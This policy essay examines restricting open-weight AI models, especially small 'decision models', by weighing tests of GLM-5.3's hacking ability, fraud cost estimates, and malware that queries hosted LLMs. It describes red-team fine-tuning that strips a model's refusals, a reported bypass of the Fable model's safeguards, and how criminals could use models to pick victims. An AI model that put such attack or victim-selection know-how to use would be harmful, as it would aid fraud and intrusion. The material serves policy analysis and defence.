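The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular has no model to sell, but security firms gain customers when companies worry about attacks.

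Other evidence suggests less danger. In July, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 appeared only weeks later, so that result may reveal little about the newest open models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Supporters of restriction can answer that a model on a private machine leaves no records with its maker, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. That is a fair reply, but it means a lack of known attacks could never count against their case, so they have to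 rely on tests of what the models can do.

### What Amodei wants restricted

Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, before release, rather than ban open weights. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. His statement calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never sought to prohibit open weights as a category.

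He also disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a vaccination campaign takes years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before release. He accepts that the tests might show open models to be no more dangerous than closed ones, or that new training methods might make open models safer.

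### Whether the argument covers decision models

Amodei's statement doesn't mention decision models, and the exemption he favours would probably cover most of them. The tests of GLM-5.3 aren't relevant to them either, because a decision model can't write an exploit. Anyone who wants to restrict small decision models needs a separate argument, and the best one may be that an attacker with a local copy doesn't depend on a supplier. The argument below is based on prices and invented figures, and no observed attack supports it.

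A fraudster who sorts targets with a hosted model can lose access at any time. If a replacement account costs $50 and lasts for 10,000 requests before the service closes it, sorting each person costs an extra half a cent. In the earlier example of a million people with 1,000 viable targets, this lowers the profit from $346,000 to $341,000, and the fraud continues. To eliminate the profit, the service would have to close each account within about 145 requests.

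If the same 1,000 viable people were spread over a list of 100 million, replacement accounts would cost $500,000. The fraud could bring in at most $400,000 at the hit rate assumed earlier, so it would lose money however accurate the model was. Some schemes with rare targets are therefore profitable only if the fraudster can make an enormous number of requests without interruption, which an open-weight model allows. At the speed its developers report, Laya could answer one question about each of 100 million people in about 1,000 hours (six weeks) on a single Nvidia T4, or in about a day on forty of them.

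A government could find it harder to control copies of a small model like Laya than copies of GLM-5.3, even though Laya can do far less. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so most attackers would have to rent machines from a company that could cut off their access. Laya's 421 million parameters take up less than a gigabyte at the usual two bytes each, so the model fits on an ordinary laptop.

Closing an account may also be the only safeguard that works on a decision model. A request to estimate whether somebody will reply to a message looks the same from a fraudster as from a sales team, so training the model to refuse wouldn't help much. But a service can use millions of requests from one customer, along with payment details and complaints from victims, to decide whether to close the account. If the weights are released, a fraudster can run the model without an account, so the service has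 neither those records nor a way to cut off access. The fraudster can also retrain the model privately on past successes to make it more accurate, which was worth more than a lower price in most of the earlier examples.

This argument assumes that services would recognise the fraud, but a patient criminal could split the work among accounts that all look like small businesses. If services rarely caught anyone, keeping the weights closed would achieve little. Retraining is also of limited use to a fraudster whose targets are rare, because there are few past successes to train on. The weights of Decider, d1-3B, Laya and others are already public, so a restriction could apply only to later models. It would matter only if those models were much better at choosing victims.

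The same reasoning extends to censorship. Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build powerful AI and use it for repression, and he says whether they release the weights is irrelevant to that danger. China can train its own models in secret, but a poorer government without an AI industry might depend on a foreign service that could refuse to screen its citizens' messages. With an open-weight decision model, that government could screen them on its own computers.

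### Supply from abroad

Opponents of restriction object that if one country stops its companies from releasing weights, people will download them from another. Amodei accepts a version of this point, arguing that barring US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

He would act earlier in the supply chain by stopping sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on smuggling, since he believes that Chinese companies can't build models more powerful than American ones without US chips. He would also act against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so needs far less computing power. These measures would slow the development of the strongest Chinese models, whether or not their makers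 planned to release them. On this view, even a delay helps, because it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that open models currently lag closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks.

Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation is possible, at least on biological weapons, because China would be in danger too. Z.ai's decision to delay releasing weights, citing safety, gives him some support. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai also promised to reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions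 for verified users. A promise like that is hard to keep once the weights are public, and Anthropic's researchers built exploits with the model a month later.

These measures would do little about decision models made abroad. Chip controls limit very large training runs, but decision models don't need them, and one Amazon engineer built such a model in a weekend. A global testing scheme would have to cover every small team that could do the same, including many of the startups and universities that Amodei would exempt.

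## The case for open release

Supporters of open release accept that nobody can recall published weights. They think restriction would be worse, because attackers would still find capable models, while defenders would lose tools they can run privately and adapt. They also think restriction would make it harder for outsiders to examine the models society relies on, and would give a few companies more power over everyone who depends on those models.

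Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models help defenders, because without them a few wealthy organisations would hold abilities that attackers can get elsewhere. A hospital's security team, for example, may not want to send an outside company a list of its unpatched computers. With its own copy of a model, it can analyse the list on the premises and train the model on attacks it has seen. Hugging Face favours agents that choose from actions people have specified beforehand and ask for approval at certain steps. A decision model could make some of those choices, though Hugging Face was discussing Claude Mythos. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open release, since its business is hosting open models.

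### The July 2026 letter

The letter that Amodei disputed, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July 2026, days after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Nvidia's original version (2026) has 25 signatories. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed later. Microsoft's page for the letter puts the number of signatories at more than 270 by 3 August.

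The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They concede that a maker cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they say closed models can also fail or be misused in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

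They ask the US government to:

- widen access to computing power for startups and researchers
- pay for shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- use targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models, and leave ordinary distillation alone

The letter contains no figures or studies. It relies mainly on an analogy with open-source software, which runs most of the internet. The analogy is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms to actual victims, the weights will already be public when the protections take effect. If a laboratory demonstration counts, the signatories' position is closer to Amodei's than it looks.

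Many signatories would profit from what they recommend.

| What they sell | Examples among the signatories | How open weights could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More organisations need hardware to run models |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave | Customers rent machines for downloaded models |
| Models | Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere | Published weights attract users and developers |
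| Decision models (all launched after the letter) | Cloudflare, Perplexity, Liquid AI, Together AI | All four have published weights |

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia does well when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. He still takes the argument about concentrated power seriously.

### Saxe's argument from adoption

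Joshua Saxe started the team at Meta that tested advanced models' hacking abilities, as he told the podcast ChinaTalk. His reasoning, set out by Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, runs as follows:

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so the outcome depends on who adopts them, how and how fast.
2. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips and can check their software before releasing it.
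3. Skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose. Defenders are losing, so they have more to gain from AI and a stronger reason to adopt it quickly.
4. Attackers avoid closed models, where staff watch for abuse. They can use open-weight models, which are only months behind, and retrain them for hacking. Makers should therefore offer closed models' full hacking skills widely, with monitoring, so that defenders have the best tools.
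5. American companies should also release stronger open weights. Otherwise, most AI work in democracies might end up running on models under China's indirect control, including work that issues commands to important servers.
6. Stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation between the US and China than the two have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

Saxe would put the effort into basic repairs, such as closing exposed administration pages, requiring a second login factor and replacing software with known flaws.

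His evidence is that attackers have had AI that writes convincing messages for several years without transforming their operations. He also cites reports from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which mostly found that AI improved existing tactics. All of this evidence predates GLM-5.3 and the wave of attacks in autumn 2026. The point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, who gain most from a tool that replaces skill. Organisations that still haven't turned on two-factor authentication may not adopt AI quickly, however much they need it.

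Saxe admits that stronger American open weights would help attackers, but thinks dependence on Chinese models is much more dangerous. He doesn't estimate the size of either risk. A Chinese model running on an American company's own servers doesn't have to send anything to China, so the danger would have to come from harmful behaviour trained into the weights. That danger would be manageable if inspection could reliably find such behaviour, but if it can't, open weights are less transparent than the letter's signatories suggest.

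In a companion post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe lists long-running investment and romance frauds that need little human supervision among the things that retrained open-weight models make possible. Such a model would help the fraudster in the earlier hypothetical example more than a decision model would. The fraudster would make money even without sorting the list of a million people if each approach cost less than 50 cents, and a chat model that could hold the whole conversation might get the cost that low.

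### Controlling a provider and controlling a capability

In *Model Panic*, the think tank R Street Institute proposes judging any restriction by whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can reach it easily and who has to find another way.

R Street applies the test to Claude Mythos. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". R Street concludes that Anthropic controlled access to the model, but the capability still spread beyond the defenders it had chosen.

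Governments may have reached a similar view. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think they can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users.

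The evidence from Vidoc and Aisle has limits. Flaws are easier to find in software where another model has just found serious ones than in software chosen at random. A model that can find a flaw also may not be able to exploit it. Aspen Digital quotes the testing company XBOW as saying GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier, yet GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's harder exploitation benchmark.

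R Street's argument also weakens part of the case for release. If defenders can match a restricted model by combining older ones, they lose less when a maker withholds a new one. Forcing attackers to find another way also has some value if it takes them enough time or money.

### Power in a few hands

Events in June 2026 gave supporters of open release an example of dependence on one supplier. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told White House officials that it had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because the rule was too complex to apply. The worldwide outage lasted 18 days, according to R Street, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines could have kept working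 through it.

The Stimson Center argues that access restrictions need scrutiny if a government can also use them as political leverage over companies. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open Language Models* that people want open models partly because they question whether any one group can be trusted to govern such a powerful technology. The letter's signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

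Open release reduces this dependence but does not end it. Anyone who downloads a very large model still needs chips and data centres, which a few companies supply. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* roughly estimates that running a model of Mythos's size would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day. A small decision model fits on a laptop, so its users can be far more independent.

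### What Lambert revised

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model family OLMo and writes Interconnects, has revised part of his case. In April he welcomed the 6 to 18 months that open models take to match closed ones, saying the delay balanced safety with a useful open ecosystem. He also said that hacking might make it hard to justify releasing some future models. GLM-5.3, which he considers the first open model to reach Mythos's level, arrived in less than five months.

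In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had come out in April. He expected more attacks, but no sudden jump in danger. A flood of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) withdrew the word "fine" for readers who had not expected a turbulent period. Lambert now expects that companies will be forced to change how they maintain software, at great expense, and he gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability.

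He "largely" stands by the rest, though he says he is nervous and no expert in security. He still considers warnings of an "actual disaster" exaggerated, because the trouble has so far fallen on companies that run large digital products, while public infrastructure keeps working. The people who respond to attacks are under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system is coping. He also cites Epoch AI, a research group that used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it. He points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

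That last point is only mildly reassuring, since criminals have been luring people to websites for decades. Responders would likely also be overworked early in a worse crisis. The absence of a collapse counts against the most alarming forecasts, but GLM-5.3 has been publicly available for only two months.

### Decision models on private machines

Privacy is a stronger argument for releasing the weights of decision models than for releasing those of most chat models. An employee can choose what to paste into a chatbot, but a bank that uses a decision model to screen payments has to send it every payment. If another company hosts the model, that company receives a record of all the bank's customers. With open weights, the bank can run the model on its own computers and avoid sharing that record.

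Decision models have become easy to run. In September 2026 Ollama (2026), whose software runs AI models on personal computers, added three downloadable decision models. One of them, Nimble, averaged 91 milliseconds per decision on a high-end MacBook Pro. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser* runs small models inside a web page, and the user's text never leaves the page. On 102 of TypeSafe's public test cases, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.5%, compared with a published 88.3% for Jev. The gap is about four cases, too few to show which model is better. The 2-billion-parameter model, the default on desktops, scored 63.7%. The developers warn that the probabilities aren't calibrated, so a bank couldn't safely use them to set thresholds.

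The cost argument depends on volume. A company that judges 10,000 messages a day, each 500 tokens long, would pay Jev about 21 cents a day, which hardly justifies buying hardware. At 100 million messages, the daily bill is $2,100. Laya would need the 1,000 hours on an Nvidia T4 estimated earlier, so running it privately is cheaper if a T4 costs less than $2.10 an hour. This ignores staff costs and assumes that messages of this length don't slow Laya down. But Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) lists a hosted version of Perplexity's smaller open-weight Decider at $0.01 per million tokens. At that price, the daily bill is $500 and the break-even point falls to 50 cents an hour. Some large users would therefore save most of the money by switching hosts.

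Switching to a local model is fairly simple. Ollaya's *Run decision models locally* describes a tool that accepts requests in TypeSafe's format, so a program written for Jev can call a local model instead. The company would still need to check its thresholds, because two models can give different probabilities for the same case. It should also read the licence, because according to Lambert's lecture, some open-weight licences restrict uses or require large companies to seek permission. Decider and Cloudflare's Clef use Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them.

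With its own copy of an open-weight model, a bank can keep the exact version that made a disputed decision, rerun the case a year later with one detail changed, and measure the model's errors on the bank's records, although the weights don't explain the model's decisions. The bank can then retrain the model to correct those errors. TypeSafe's customers can also test a version of Jev, but only while TypeSafe offers it.

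### Weights that nobody can withdraw

Supporters of open release have two main answers to the objection that release is permanent. One is that permanence protects users. A hospital can build its work around a downloaded model without risking a shutdown by a company or government, like the one Fable's users faced in June. But the same protection means that nobody can disable a fraudster's copy.

The other answer concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of $500 million in harm justified up to $24.5 million in losses from delay while the maker tested the model. If attackers would do 90% of that harm anyway with other models, the release adds only $50 million, and testing justifies at most $2 million in losses from delay. Releasing another small decision model similar to several already public could add less harm than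 benefit, and then no delay would be worthwhile.

This reasoning can excuse too much, because each maker can say that its own model adds little to the previous release, even as many small improvements add up to a large one. The fact that released weights can't be recalled may also matter for longer with decision models than with hacking models. A model that finds software flaws loses some of its value as companies repair them, but a model that is good at picking out people who will trust a stranger could stay useful to criminals for years.

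## The case for deciding release model by model

Amodei wants to test the most capable models before release, and the July letter's signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harm. Supporters of a third view would estimate how much harm each model adds and set access to it accordingly, choosing a public download, a fully closed service, or one of several levels in between. GLM-5.3 and a small decision model could then get different levels of access.

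### Measuring the harm a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from how security engineers analyse threats to computer systems. One of its two worked examples is the use of image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

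| Step | What the assessor works out | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals or online groups alter photos of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media companies can remove the images |
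| Added risk | What open models change | Users can tune a model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use it |
| Ease of defence | Whether new defences could offset the change | Nobody can suppress models that run on a phone, but platforms can act against specially tuned versions |
| Uncertainty | What the verdict assumes | Small or encrypted platforms may not cooperate |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. In their other example, the automated search for software flaws, they judged the added risk to be low. They made that judgment in February 2024, and the 2026 tests of GLM-5.3 make it hard to defend now. A maker who had released a model because of it could not have taken the model back when the evidence changed.

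Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. One, a study of spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to each recipient), left out existing defences and gave no evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues say an incomplete study can still be right about the danger. But it can't show on its own that open models made the danger worse.

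### Applying the steps to Clef

Clef, the decision model that Cloudflare released on 1 October 2026, is a useful test case because Cloudflare has published some comparisons with rivals. It has 27 billion parameters, and a smaller version, Clef-flash, has 9 billion. According to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026), which quotes The Register, Cloudflare built both on Qwen, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

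Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example downloads Clef-flash to sort a list of a million people. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory and fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. The full Clef needs about 54 gigabytes and costlier hardware. This threat is hypothetical, because there is no documented case of a fraudster using a decision model this way. Clef also reads images, and its use by a government to screen pictures would need a separate assessment.

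**Existing risk.** When Clef came out, the fraudster could already rent Jev, call a cheap chat model or download one of the decision models that Ollama had added in September. The fraudster could also read option probabilities straight from Qwen, as SemIf's developers do with unmodified language models. To quantify the existing risk, an assessor would need evidence, currently missing, of how many frauds already sort their targets by machine and how much the victims lose.

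Existing defences such as spam filters, account closures and banks stopping or reversing transfers all act after the fraudster has chosen a target, so they should work about as well whichever model made the choice. How well they work against this particular fraud is unknown.

**Added risk.** Clef's added risk depends on how it compares with the best model the fraudster could already get. Cloudflare's own ranking puts Clef ahead of other open decision models on accuracy and slightly behind on speed, but at launch nobody had reproduced the scores for the benchmark's official ranking. Le Fil IA gives two of the comparisons with Jev. Clef scored higher on BANKING77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions (94.20 to 79.74), and lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (48.0 to 78.3). The most serious gap in the evidence is that results this uneven are weak evidence of how well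 Clef would pick out people who will send money to a stranger.

An assessor can also compare the open release with a closed one. The difference in risk depends on how often Cloudflare would have noticed and closed a fraudster's account. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work.

**Ease of defence.** Banks and email companies can download Clef too, and use it to flag suspicious messages. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) explains that security teams can similarly use decision models to sort alerts at low cost. But it also reports scans in which security software had already marked 51% of the infected machines as dealt with, and better sorting won't help with a case that another program has already closed.

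The comparison assumes that Clef stays as Cloudflare released it, but Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) also announced a service for fine-tuning decision models on a customer's own data. Eight days later, Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) announced a version that also takes audio and video, which could matter a good deal to a censor. An assessment of the original Clef wouldn't have covered that version.

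Releasing Clef appears to have added little risk of fraud, mainly because fraudsters had several substitutes. This provisional conclusion deserves little confidence until someone compares Clef with those substitutes on a task that resembles choosing victims. Even a firm conclusion about the risk wouldn't settle whether to release the model, because the six steps leave out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of withholding a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

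### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

Before 2025, makers of open-weight models often assessed danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests, but that count no longer applies once somebody retrains the model. OpenAI tried a different method before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

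The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. Then they trained it separately in two dangerous fields: biology, using specialist questions and access to a web browser, and hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help towards making known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with browsing, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. The hacking training barely helped. In simulated networks,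 every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach the High level. OpenAI then published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, so the error is on the cautious side. But their estimate of its absolute ability could be too low, because they admit that they used simple tools and small training sets, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws.

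The main criticism is that OpenAI made the decision about its own product. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI relied on its internal framework and had no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI did get outside help, including tests by SecureBio and comments from the evaluator METR, but it defined the High level, trained the altered models and made the final decision itself.

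Complete independence could also make the test less reliable. OpenAI used its best training methods to try to make the model dangerous. An outside tester may not have those methods, and a weaker attempt could make the model wrongly appear safe. An outside body could instead inspect the developer's work and decide whether the result justifies release.

In 2026, outside testing of open models sometimes came too late to affect their release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 nearly three weeks after the weights came out.

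For a decision model, retraining is the more important half of OpenAI's method, because a model that writes no text has little to refuse. Fine-tuning can improve a small model like Laya so much that testing only the original version would badly understate what a fraudster could do with it. A tester could fine-tune Clef on a similar but harmless task, such as predicting which sales prospects will reply and which will buy, and then measure its false positives. This would cost far less than the gpt-oss study because the models are much smaller.

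The tester should also use a downloaded copy. According to OpenRouter, Cloudflare's hosted service reads only about the first 2,000 tokens of a long text sent to Clef-flash. The model itself accepts up to 64,000, so someone running it privately wouldn't have the host's limit.

### Degrees of access

Test results are more useful when the maker can do something between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose that makers open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. The report describes several levels of access:

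- **Public download**, which would probably remain suitable for most models.
- **Vetted download**, for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Only researchers with checked credentials would get the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data.
- **Sandboxed use**, in which researchers and developers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.
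- **No open access**, which may become the safest choice for some future models, even if most of the world then has to go without them.

A model would move to a tighter level when tests for specific threats showed it had crossed a threshold. The Centre for Future Generations wants AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields like chemical weapons. Developers would follow the resulting standards and run the access schemes. In their article on gpt-oss, Özcan and colleagues say the decision should also depend on current conditions, so a model too dangerous to release today might be acceptable once defences improve.

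Vetted downloads are vulnerable because a single leak makes the weights public. Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. If each approved researcher had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 researchers and 92% with 500. Sandboxed use avoids this problem, but researchers lose the privacy and independence that make downloads attractive.

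Most decision models would probably stay at the first level. *Beyond the Binary* is mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, and it warns against treating all open-weight models alike when some popular ones are about 400 times larger than others. But a model that is unusually good at choosing victims would not cross a threshold for hacking or biological weapons. A more suitable threshold could be the accuracy needed to make the fraud described earlier, with 100 million names, profitable. If a fine-tuned model reached that accuracy and no downloadable model came close, its maker would have a reason to restrict it.

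Assessors might struggle to keep up with new models. Le Fil IA counted at least 20 alternatives to Jev about four weeks after its launch, or roughly one every working day. Grouping models that share a base, such as Qwen, would save some work.

### When every step looks small

A developer that compares each release with what is already available can end up releasing a long series of models that nobody would have approved together. Özcan and colleagues raise this problem when they call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a "moving target". Wallace and colleagues also raise it, and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

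The invented fraud with a million people shows how this could happen. Suppose makers release four decision models in turn, each one percentage point better than the last at ranking a viable person above a non-viable one. The fraudster always uses the newest model and sets the most profitable cut-off.

| Chance of ranking the pair correctly | Victims | Victims added by this release | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
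| 95% (already available) | 567 | n/a | $203,000 |
| 96% | 620 | 53 | $232,000 |
| 97% | 678 | 58 | $266,000 |
| 98% | 744 | 66 | $307,000 |
| 99% | 827 | 83 | $362,000 |

A rule that blocked any release adding more than 100 victims would allow all four models, which together add 260. If assessors always compared new models with the original 95% model, the second release would exceed the limit, because it brings the total increase to 111.

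A limit measured from a fixed starting point does little once one company has published a 97% model, because another company that withholds an equally good one protects almost nobody. The limit works only if every capable maker respects it, which probably requires binding law. Even after a company crosses it, a count of the total harm is still useful for warning banks and governments that they need stronger defences.

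### When models work together

Testing one model at a time can also miss what that model makes possible in combination with others. Wallace and colleagues allowed for a version of this problem by comparing gpt-oss with a copy of o3 trained not to refuse, partly because an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look safe.

Decision models are especially open to this objection because they always need other software to act on their answers. The fraud with 100 million names lost money when it used the decision model alone, so an assessor might reasonably call that model harmless. But the fraud became profitable once a larger model checked the decision model's selections, and both models could pass if they were tested separately.

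A stronger chat model to pair with the decision model may also be released later. The loss from using the decision model alone assumes that each approach costs $5. If a future chat model could handle the conversations and bring that cost below about 40 cents, the fraud would make money with the decision model alone doing the sorting. Approaching everyone without sorting would still lose money unless the cost fell below half a cent. Between those two costs, the fraud would be profitable only with the old decision model. An assessor who had allowed for a tenfold fall in the cost of an approach, to 50 cents, would still have approved the decision model's release.

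Assessors can test a decision model alongside the best models available today and leave a margin for better ones, but they can't foresee every combination. Those who assess the later chat model are in a better position, because the decision models it could be combined with will already be public. They should count the frauds that the new model makes profitable when combined with those decision models, even if it looks no more dangerous than competing models when tested alone.

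## What attackers have done with callable models so far

AI companies and security firms have documented no attack that is known to have used a decision model. That is weak evidence of safety, because Jev launched only in September 2026 and the most detailed report on misuse covers activity up to August. But spies, criminals and police forces have used other callable models since at least 2025. Their cases show which jobs attackers give to a model, and so how much a model that only chooses among options might help them.

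### Malware that queries a model

Malware normally contains all its instructions. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported malware called LAMEHUG that got some of its instructions from an AI model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers the same program under the name PROMPTSTEAL. Google attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, and says it was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

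The program posed as an image generator. In the background, it sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, and received Windows commands for gathering details of the computer and copying documents. It ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. The attackers had already specified what to collect and from which folders, so the model had very little to decide, and they could have written the commands themselves. Using the model probably helped them avoid detection, since antivirus software can't recognise commands that aren't in the file. Google observed the malware in use against Ukraine but doesn't give the number of victims.

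Other malware has used models in similar ways, though much of it was experimental.

| Malware | Model | What the model supplied | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Qwen2.5-Coder: open weights, hosted by Hugging Face | Commands to collect files and system details | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tools the victim had installed | A search for passwords and other secrets | Yes |
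| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini: closed | New versions of the malware's own code | None: still in development |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini: closed | Code that fetches and runs more malware | None known: probably a proof of concept |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss: open weights, run through Ollama | Scripts to search, steal and encrypt files | None: academic prototype |

Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025. Its developers had disabled the function that replaced the program's code, and the samples couldn't break into anything. HONESTCUE appeared that September. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group judges that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. It also says that no state-backed hacking group had yet gained "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

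People can easily mistake a malware sample for evidence of a crime, as the case of PromptLock shows. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment.

The QUIETVAULT malware comes closest to using a model to make decisions. It steals login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to share code, and then uses the victim's own AI tools to search the computer for other secrets. A decision model could judge whether a file contains a password, but much simpler software can recognise many passwords and keys by their format.

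### What a hosted model gives defenders

A program that calls a hosted model usually contains the text of its requests and an API key, which identifies the customer's account. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain how their team at the security firm SentinelOne used both to hunt for malware. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that contained over 6,000 different keys in total.

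A key in a file doesn't prove bad intent, because developers of harmless apps also leave keys in their code. The team therefore also searched for embedded prompts and used small language models to judge whether the prompts looked malicious. They found a program, which they named MalTerminal, that may be the earliest known malware to use a language model.

Defenders who have a key can report it to the provider, which can look up the account and cancel the key. Every copy of the malware that relies on that key then loses access to the model. Stolen keys make this less effective. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker's traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic, and the hacker's software could switch between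 keys.

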